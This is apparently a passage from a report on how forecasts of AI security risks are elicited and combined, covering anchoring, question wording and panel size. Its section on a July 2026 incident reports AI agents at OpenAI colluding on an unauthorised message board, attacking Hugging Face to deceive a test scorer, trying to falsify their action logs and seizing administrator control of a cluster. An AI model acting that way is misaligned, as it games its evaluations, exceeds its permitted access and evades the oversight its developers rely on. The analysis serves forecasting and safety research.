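| Confirmation before 2027 that the July 2026 "swarm" took OpenAI weights | Metaculus | September 2026 | 14 | 7% |

The numbers concern different events, so they don't contradict one another. They also come from very few people. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the forecast for a theft or leak rose by 11 percentage points while the number of forecasters rose from six to seven. In a group that small, one newcomer or one change of mind can cause a shift that large, so the rise isn't good evidence that the danger grew.

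The 41% on Manifold looks high. With the invented rates above, only 30% of thefts would become public. If there were at most one theft, a 41% chance of disclosure would imply a 137% chance of theft, which is impossible. Either the traders expected more than one theft, they expected a much larger share of thefts to become public, or the price was wrong. One automated trader estimated the probability at 18% and bet against the price.

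By early December 2026, no developer or government was known to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The Meta and Mistral model leaks that RAND knew of had happened by early 2024. Under a rule that requires public confirmation, the answer so far is "no". For the reasons above, this answer is only weak evidence about whether states have secretly stolen weights.

### Forecasts under a condition

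In a conditional question, forecasters estimate the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute used this format in Wave 9 of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked forecasters how likely an AI-linked global catastrophe was under different scenarios of AI progress, defining a catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The scenarios included "slow progress", in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and "rapid progress", in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

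| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each of these figures assumes a particular scenario, so a reader who wants the experts' overall probability of a catastrophe also needs to know how likely each scenario is. If rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress the remaining 70%, the probability by 2050 would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1%, or 2.2%. With a 10% chance of rapid progress, it would be 1.4%. Progress could also fall between the two scenarios, so a full calculation would need a third term.

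Adding a condition to a question helps locate disagreements. Someone who gives a catastrophe a low probability may think AI will advance slowly, or may expect rapid progress but think society will cope. An unconditional question can't distinguish these views. For security forecasts, a conditional question could specify a security level or state that a government has just discovered a theft. If the questions had included a condition describing the fast-moving world of *AI 2027*, Dean would not have had to adjust the January 2025 answers.

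Faster AI progress may not be the only cause of the fivefold difference in risk in the LEAP table. A world in which AI advances rapidly may also have weaker regulation or more tension between states, and a forecaster would include those effects in the estimate. The institute claims only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the added risk. The experts did give a direct reason for the difference. In their written comments, both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

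Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. At most one of the scenarios can come true, so the forecasts for the other can never be scored. Somebody must also decide which scenario occurred, and a vague description of AI progress can cause as much dispute as a vague description of theft. LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses are easier to check because they use a number that the FBI publishes. The median expert expected reported losses in 2031 to be $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. The FBI's number leaves out unreported losses, just as a count of confirmed thefts leaves out undetected ones.

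Readers can easily leave out the condition when they quote a result. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that a major AI-driven harm event would happen by 2035, assuming one happens by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, so the unconditional probability by 2035 is roughly 0.62 × 0.5, or 31%.

### The July 2026 incident as a test of definitions

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

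For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often saying that they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions.

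This account of their motives differs from OpenAI's first one. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions, but they had already found a general way to produce the answers. A question about their motives that closed in July would probably have resolved incorrectly, so the rules for resolving questions about complicated incidents should allow time for an investigation.

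Even the date of the escape depends on the wording. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, agents gained administrator access to an internal service on 26 June, and they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. The public didn't learn of this until the second half of July. In July 2025, the 14 forecasters in Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) had a median date of 10 July 2028 and gave only a 25% chance that it would happen before 30 January 2027. All of the possible dates fall before then, which suggests that the group expected the event too late, although events with a probability below 25% do happen.

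A stricter test is whether the incident meets the definitions in the *AI 2027* security forecast. The forecast defines "partial subversion", in which an AI can run unmonitored work, in two ways. In its summary, people must be "unwitting or unable" to regain control without shutting the computers down entirely, but in its main text they must be "unable" to do so.

OpenAI's technical report describes events that come close. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of computers in OpenAI's research environment and created a workload with special privileges on it. An alert about unusual activity led to an investigation the same day. Responders ended six workloads that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and began to rebuild the cluster.

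Under the "unwitting" version, there is a good case that this was partial subversion, if only briefly. However, it is unclear how much unmonitored work the agents could have run, and Dean did not specify how long people must remain unaware. Earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to the agents' activity on OpenAI's network, and they decided that the test need not stop. That episode is just as hard to classify, because staff knew that something was happening but did not grasp its significance. Under the "unable" version, the incident probably does not count, since people did regain control, though someone could still argue that rebuilding a cluster amounts to shutting it down.

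It is also unclear what counts as "an AI". Dean's definition refers to a single AI, but the incident involved many copies of several models that built on one another's work. One internal model led the attack on Hugging Face, and a different one took control of the cluster, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

The case for self-exfiltration is much weaker. The agents ran code and stored files on other companies' machines, but that is different from copying the weights, and OpenAI's timeline of the incident doesn't list any such copying. By 23 July the company had locked down the weights of the model family responsible, except for one version that it found and shut down on 29 July.

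The independent investigation can't establish whether the agents took their own weights, because the extent of the security breach was outside its scope and almost all of its data ended on 13 July. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, argued that the public evidence is consistent with the agents having done so, though he doubted that they had. On present evidence, the incident does not meet the definition of self-exfiltration.

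For December 2026, Dean gave OpenBrain's AI a 1% chance of partial subversion and a less than 1% chance of self-exfiltration, in each case if it tried. How strongly the incident counts against the 1% forecast depends on the choice between "unwitting" and "unable". Suppose a rival had said 30%. If the incident counts as partial subversion, it favours the rival's forecast by 30 to 1. If it counts as a failed attempt, it slightly favours Dean's, by 0.99 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. Dean also did not say whether his 1% applied to one agent or to all of a company's agents together. If 100 agents each had an independent 1% chance, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, but the real agents shared their discoveries, so their chances were not independent.

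The figure for self-exfiltration can be tested only if the agents tried to copy themselves, because an AI that doesn't try provides no evidence about whether it would have succeeded. The agents' known motives, however, concerned the test they were taking.

The incident also doesn't directly test the January 2025 poll, which was about an AI taking over its own server, or escaping, in a data centre with SL4 security. OpenAI's research cluster was not known to meet that standard, and the security forecast predicted only SL3 security for OpenBrain's weights in December 2026. The breach alone can't prove that the cluster fell short of SL4, because by that reasoning no SL4 data centre could be breached. Establishing whether the cluster met SL4 would have required an independent assessment before the incident.

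The poll's answers were also given as hacking horizons, and nobody has published the horizon of the models involved. The cluster supported the virtual machines in which the agents act. The models may run on other computers, so the cluster may not have been the agents' "own server" in the poll's sense. A success against weaker security is compatible with the respondents having been exactly right about SL4 or wrong by a factor of a hundred.

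## How wording, reference numbers and answer formats change the estimate

Experts who agree on which event a question describes may still give different probabilities depending on how the organisers ask it. A number in the question can pull answers towards it, and the answer scale can also shift them. For rare events, the format can affect the estimate more than the respondents' knowledge does.

### Anchoring

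Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they saw beforehand. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the best-known experiment. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

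Psychologists often measure an anchor's strength by dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors. Here that gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 36%. The result would be 0% if people ignored the wheel and 100% if they repeated its number.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number in front of them, move towards a more plausible value and stop too soon. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler later proposed selective recall. To decide whether the answer could be as high as 65, people search their memory for facts that support a number that high, and those facts are still on their minds when they give their own estimate. In one experiment, people who had compared the average price of a German car with a high number were then quicker to recognise the names of expensive makes, while those given a low number were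 quicker to recognise cheap ones.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. More time and a reason to continue may be enough for people who stop adjusting too early. But people who have recalled one-sided evidence may use the extra time to recall more of it, so asking them why the number might be wrong should help more. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tried asking this in 2000 with German car mechanics and dealers. The experts' valuations of a used car differed by about 1,000 marks depending on whether the researcher had mentioned a high or a low price. When he also asked for arguments against that price, the difference fell to about 350 marks.

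Anchoring has held up well in replications. For the first *Many Labs* project (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The averages of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups were roughly 1.2 to 2.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.93 in the original study. But the anchors were true statements. Some participants read that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, others that it is less than 6,000, and both groups then estimated the distance. Either statement is useful information to someone who doesn't know the distance, so these effects combine anchoring with reasonable use of a hint.

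Expertise gives only limited protection against the influence of a reference number. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and business students value a house after showing them different asking prices. The agents' valuations moved by 41% of the gap between the asking prices, and the students' by 48%. Some of that movement may be reasonable, because an asking price can be a useful hint about a house's value. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) used a number with no such relevance, having German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. The average sentence was about five months after a total of 3 and about eight months after a total of 9.

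These participants were not security professionals. People with a firm estimate should be harder to sway, but few people in any profession have one for how capable an AI must be to escape from an SL4 data centre.

### Tasks, occupations and dates

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, tests the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of its questions. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results and was published in a journal two years later. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while another estimated when they could do the same for every *occupation*.

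| Question | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines doing every occupation is 69 years later than the date for every task, and the gap exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. The gap is surprising because occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation.

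The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" may not be the only cause of the difference. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add that some people may have pictured physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

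People citing the result can easily omit such details. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cites the gap as a framing effect but describes the first question as one about machines that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical human. Someone who read only that description would not be surprised by a later date for *all* occupations.

The survey also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both formats give points on the same curve of probability over time, but the results differed. For machines that can do every task, the estimate reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years group and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group.

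*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, reports an effect of this kind in every prediction question and in the pilot studies. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. This stops the organisers' choice of format from deciding the result, but the average is reliable only if the two formats' errors roughly cancel. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* also pools the answers about tasks and occupations, which produces a date between two very different ones.

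Security forecasts use both formats. Respondents to the January 2025 poll behind *AI 2027* gave a probability that a Stargate-sized cluster would meet SL5 before 2028, while Metaculus asked for the date when an AI would first gain unauthorised access to outside systems. If the pattern carries over, asking for a date will make the same danger seem nearer than asking for its probability by a given year.

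Other changes of wording matter much less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods lists three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The first covered any future AI advances, the second added a limit of 100 years, and the third was specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI. The median was 10% for the third version and 5% for the other two, even though the third describes only some of the catastrophes covered by the first and so can't be more likely. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But people favour round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can also move a median from 5% to 10%.

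### Odds instead of percentages

The largest reported effect of an answer format on AI risk estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", and the median was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

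The often-repeated factor of 750,000 is the ratio of the two medians for extinction from any cause. The ratio for AI-caused extinction is 600,000. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, used the 750,000 figure to show how strongly the way a question is presented can affect answers.

In the follow-up, the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and also showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was close to 1 in 10 million, as one would expect if the examples worked as anchors. Percentages may also anchor answers, since people mostly see them as whole numbers between 1 and 99. To separate the effect of the format from that of the examples, the organisers would need four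 groups: percentages and odds, each with and without the examples.

It is also unclear how much of the effect would remain among experts. An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected it to be weaker among participants in the main tournament, because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could matter. The median domain expert in the tournament gave AI-caused extinction a 3% chance, and an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still reduce that to 0.005%.

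AI Impacts doubts that its respondents' 5% stands for a tiny probability. People who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave answers well above 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher answers than the others. By October 2025, AI Impacts knew of only one study that had found the effect, and pointed out that the lower answers need not be better.

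The last point seems right, since reading about lightning and presidents teaches people nothing about AI. The first is weaker than it looks, because the graduates in the institute's sample also had a median of 5% before they saw the other format. Their answers suggest that many had no stable estimate for either format to measure. Someone who only feels that extinction is "possible but unlikely" can express that as 5% or as 1 in 15 million, depending on which numbers seem small at the time.

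### Vote shares presented as probabilities

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Forecasting Research Institute, November 2025), the report on the first three waves of LEAP, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. The experts had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, but they were asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality, not how likely each one was.

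A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Bouchard, who raised the problem that month, compared it to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through what a careful expert should have answered. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it anyway if it doesn't. The average share of votes for "rapid" is then

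0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so an answer of 36% has the best expected score. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely of the two cases. The best answer matches the expert's real belief of 23% only in special cases, such as when the expert is sure the whole panel will vote correctly.

The institute corrected the text by 2 December. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This matches the question asked, but we still don't know which question respondents thought they were answering. The scenarios filled more than three pages, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the task. The report's original footnote had described yet another question, the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. The 23% may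 therefore mix predictions of the vote with some respondents' own probabilities for the scenario.

The institute asked about votes because they can be counted, so the organisers will be able to score the forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. A co-author of the report also argued that a question about the panel separates a stubborn expert's private opinion from what that expert's peers will think. titotal agreed that the questions need to be scorable, but wanted the institute to ask for each person's own probability as well. From a single predicted share, you can't tell whether an expert is unsure about AI or about the panel.

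Two later surveys avoid the confusion in different ways. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked people for their own probabilities of scenarios nearly identical to those in the LEAP report. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress an average probability of 61.4%. The corresponding share of votes in the LEAP report was 72%, but the respondents and dates also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a LEAP wave that asked respondents for the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute can score this probability, but it is still a forecast of the panel's opinion.

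Bouchard's first complaint was about anchoring. The "slow" scenario already included household robots that unload dishwashers and AI that could do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, and none of the three scenarios described a standstill. Calling that much progress slow might have led respondents to expect more. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. This dispute over the scenario's realism doesn't show how much it affected anyone's answer. The institute could test that by giving half the panel a fourth, slower scenario and comparing the results.

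### Private answers and scales for small probabilities

Organisers can keep other people's estimates from anchoring a participant's first answer by collecting every answer privately before they show a group figure or let anyone speak. Participants in a prediction market see the current price before they trade, and people at a workshop may hear a senior colleague's number before they have thought of their own. Private first answers also let organisers measure how much people changed their estimates afterwards, but they don't prevent anchoring on numbers in the question itself.

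Experts need an answer scale fine enough to record small probabilities. The median expert in LEAP gave a 0.08% chance of an AI-linked catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow, which nobody could enter on a slider that moves in steps of one percentage point. On a logarithmic scale, each step divides the probability by the same factor, so 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are equally far apart.

The range of a logarithmic scale also gives respondents reference points. If the scale runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, its midpoint is 1 in 10,000. If the organisers extend it to 1 in a billion, the midpoint becomes 1 in 100,000, and a respondent who marks the middle for lack of a better idea gives an estimate ten times lower. Organisers should therefore test more than one range.

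Odds avoid long decimals, but *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. It recommends giving the same figure in several formats. An elicitation form could do this automatically, so that someone who types 0.1% also sees "1 in 1,000" and can correct the entry if it isn't what they meant.

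Even a format that seems natural may not suit the subject. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to elicit probabilities from cancer specialists. They disliked marking a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1, and when they had to put several marks on one line, they tended to space them attractively. The researchers then asked them to picture 100 patients with certain characteristics. They found that hard too, because the cancer was so rare that they couldn't imagine 100 such patients. A security expert asked to picture 100 thefts of frontier model weights would have the same difficulty.

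The Forecasting Research Institute has planned research on how to elicit low probabilities. One reply to the plan, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, favours comparative judgements, in which people say whether one event is more likely than another. This way, people don't have to produce a tiny number, but the organisers still need some events with known probabilities to turn the ranking into figures. The graduates' answers suggest that the choice of those events could change the figures a great deal.

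### The four-step question

People also make ranges too narrow. When asked for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the truth, they often give one that contains it about half the time or less. Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen (2005) found that the level of confidence requested hardly affected the width, so people asked for 90% ranges gave much the same ones as people asked for 50% ranges.

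The four-step question lets the experts choose the confidence level. For a hacking horizon, the organisers would ask:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

For quantities, the IDEA protocol asks experts for four things in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. Asking for the extremes first makes experts consider reasons for both low and high values before they settle on a best guess, which might otherwise anchor the whole range. The fourth step lets them report less than 90% confidence in their range.

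Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step format in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). In three studies, 79 experts predicted rates of infectious disease or the sizes of marine animal populations. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so only 68% of the time, but this was less overconfident than in most earlier research. Two of the studies also tested a three-step format, in which the organisers set the confidence level. The four-step format produced less overconfidence than the three-step one, by 0.61 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 1.18).

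The true benefit could therefore be large or close to zero, and the comparison included only 58 people, who worked in epidemiology and ecology. The format is still worth using in a security poll because it takes little effort.

Before combining the answers, the organisers have to convert them to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 100 hours, a highest of 900, a best guess of 300 and 60% confidence. The usual conversion to 80% stretches each side of the range by 80/60:

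lowest = 300 − (300 − 100) × 80/60 = 33 hours

highest = 300 + (900 − 300) × 80/60 = 1,100 hours.

With 50% confidence, the same rule would put the lowest value at −20 hours, which is impossible. Stretching the ratios instead of the differences avoids this and gives about 70 to 1,300 hours in the first example. The conversion depends on an assumption about the shape of the expert's uncertainty, so the organisers should publish the original answers too.

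The fourth step works better for quantities than for the probability of a single event. The true length of a hacking horizon falls either inside or outside a range, but whether a theft happens can't show if a range of 20% to 40% for its probability was right.

### Possible anchors in security polls

The January 2025 poll contained several numbers that could have influenced its respondents. The sabotage question, for example, gave China's AI a one-day hacking horizon. Such a question needs some starting value, but the organisers could have given half the respondents one day and the other half ten days, then checked whether the answers changed in a way that made sense.

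A respondent's own previous answer can also be an anchor. The thresholds for root control and self-exfiltration were only 12% apart. The respondents may have thought the two almost equally hard, or they may have chosen a number for the first and adjusted it slightly for the second without considering its difficulty separately. If each person had answered only one of the two questions, similar results would have been real evidence about the difficulty of escape. But with about ten respondents, the groups would have been too small to show much.

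Removing every reference number would be a mistake, because a good base rate gives respondents useful information. Dean's starting rate of 0.5%, which he compared with the Manhattan Project's, implies a 63% chance of at least one spy among 200 researchers (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The poll's figure was 51%. If the historical comparison is apt, respondents who moved towards 63% after seeing it would have improved their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that simple rules that assume no change, or that a trend will continue, also did well against the forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament.

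Anchoring can be hard to distinguish from good use of a baseline, as a LEAP question from April 2026 shows. Experts forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. That forecast matches the trend since 2019, when task lengths had doubled roughly every seven months, because growth at that rate would turn 1.5 hours in late April into 3.4 hours by the end of December. Without that calculation, the forecast could look like insufficient adjustment from 1.5 hours.

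The baseline soon became outdated. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Extending the same trend from that result gives 6.7 hours by the end of the year. An expert who reasoned correctly from the figure at the survey's launch could still have given a forecast that was far too low.

Organisers can use a base rate and also measure its influence. They would first ask each expert for a private answer without it, then show the base rate with its date and source, ask for one reason it might mislead, and collect a second answer. If they publish both sets of answers, readers who distrust the base rate can use the first.

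## How many people to ask and how to combine their answers

People who answer a clear question in private usually give different numbers. The organisers then have to judge whether asking more people would have added much information, and choose one figure to represent all the answers.

### Why the gain from more people stops

Averaging helps because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) describes a country fair where nearly 800 people guessed the weight of an ox and their median guess was nine pounds off. According to the paper, the average of a panel's forecasts is almost always more accurate than the panel's average member.

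The size of the benefit depends on how independent the errors are. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity, each person's error has variance *s*², and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of the average combines *n* individual variances with *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms, one for each ordered pair of people:

variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] ÷ *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

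As *n* grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero, but *r* stays where it is. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed this as the number of independent experts who would be equally informative. Independent experts have *r* = 0, so the average of *m* of them has variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

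which never exceeds 1/*r*.

| People asked | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.3 | Worth if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 27 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 111 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, ten people provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. At that correlation, the 27 people who answered the November 2024 workshop poll would provide about as much as 3.1, and adding another thousand would raise the total only to about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler warned that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on one another.

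Robin Hogarth had reached a similar conclusion in *A Note on Aggregating Opinions* (1978). He studied how closely a group's average would track the truth, depending on how well its members do individually and how strongly their opinions correlate. Groups of 8 to 12 came close to the best achievable result under a wide range of conditions. The main exceptions were groups whose opinions had a correlation below about 0.3, which could still improve a good deal with more members.

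Nobody has measured *r* for forecasts of weight theft, because that would take many resolved questions, but correlations in other fields are often high. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine were given the same five facts and forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies cited in the paper found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Some of these figures probably overstate the problem, because good forecasters also agree when they are right, and the formula concerns only their errors.

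People who make the same mistake give similar answers, so the spread of the answers doesn't show how large the shared error is. Analysts calculate the usual standard error from that spread, so it leaves the shared error out. If the correlation between people's errors (*r*) is 0.3, the true standard error is 2.3 times the calculated one for ten people, 3.5 times for 27 and 7 times for 111. Asking more people improves the average slightly, but the calculated standard error then understates the true one by a larger factor.

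A shared bias is a further problem. Correlated errors can push a group too high on one question and too low on the next, whereas a bias pushes it the same way every time. If the bias is *b*, the average squared error becomes

*b*² + *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Suppose a panel estimates how many months a company needs to reach SL4. Individual errors have a standard deviation of ten months, *r* is 0.3, and the panel tends to be five months too optimistic. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 7.9 months for ten people and 7.4 months for an infinite number of people. If the organisers could halve the bias by choosing a different ten people, the typical error would fall to 6.6 months.

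### Choosing people who add something new

An additional expert can help even if that person is less accurate than the others. Hogarth showed that organisers often gain more from someone whose opinions differ from the group's than from the most accurate person available. For example, if one expert's errors have a variance of 1, averaging in an equally accurate colleague whose errors have a 0.8 correlation with the first expert's reduces the variance only to 0.9. Averaging in an outsider instead, whose errors have a variance of 1.5 but no correlation with the first expert's, reduces it to 0.63.

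Broomell and Budescu modelled why experts' answers correlate. In their model, each expert sees the same pieces of evidence, weights each piece, adds the results and makes some random error. Experts agree more when the pieces of evidence correlate with one another (the central factor), when there are more of them, and when the experts weight them similarly. Random error makes experts agree less, so disagreement on a panel can come from carelessness rather than independent thought.

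On a panel about weight theft, a second person who has read the same public reports on AI security adds little. Someone who has investigated intrusions, run a large computing cluster or worked in counter-intelligence may draw on different evidence. A long briefing pack may make everybody better informed, but it also gives them more evidence in common, which is another reason to collect first answers before handing out the pack.

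### Small groups chosen for accuracy

A small group's average estimate can be more accurate than a large group's if its members are more skilled. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick ranked people by some sign of ability, such as accuracy on several recent questions, and averaged the estimates of the top few, typically five. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, these select crowds were accurate in a wide range of settings, while averaging everyone and following the single best person each worked well only in some. In three further experiments, people distrusted the average of a whole crowd but were willing to use the average of a select one.

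The variance formula helps to explain why five people can be enough. With a correlation of 0.3 between people's errors, a group of five has a variance of 0.44*s*², compared with 0.30*s*² for an unlimited crowd. The five will match the crowd if their individual error variance is 32% lower than average. With a correlation of 0.6, it needs to be only 12% lower, because dropping most of the crowd raises the variance less when people's errors are more alike.

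David Budescu and Eva Chen used a different test in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015). They compared the crowd's score on each question with and without a given person, then averaged the difference over many questions. They dropped people who made the crowd worse and weighted the rest by how much they had helped. Among 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, this method beat both the plain average and weights based on each person's own accuracy. They found the same with economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. A person with a mediocre individual score can do well on their measure by tending to be right when the others are wrong, and this is the kind of expert Hogarth recommended adding.

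Both methods need questions with known answers, as does performance weighting, which gives better-scoring experts more influence. The January 2025 workshop poll had about ten respondents, roughly the number Hogarth recommended. But Dean reports no test of their accuracy, so the group was small but not selected for accuracy. Finding out which of the ten were good at this kind of question would probably have helped more than asking 100 people with the same background.

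### How recruitment sets the shared bias

Whom the organisers invite determines much of the bias that panel members share. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people who worked in or studied AI, and 111 replied. They rated the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A panel of safety researchers would therefore have rejected a statement that an industry panel would have leaned towards. The safety group had only about ten members, most of them from a single fellowship. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, because all the group's published averages are multiples of one-seventh.

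Two 2026 surveys that included questions related to loss of control had very different respondents. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. The other surveyed people about to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk (threats of human extinction or similarly permanent disaster).

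| | National security practitioners | AI safety leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 111; 87% had worked for the US government or still did | 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly |
| Recruitment | 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions | Attendance at an invitation-only summit |
| Dates | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | February 2026 |
| Event | AI operates outside human control within ten years | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 |
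| Median probability | 33% | 25% |
| Middle half of answers | 15% to 75% | 14% to 50% |

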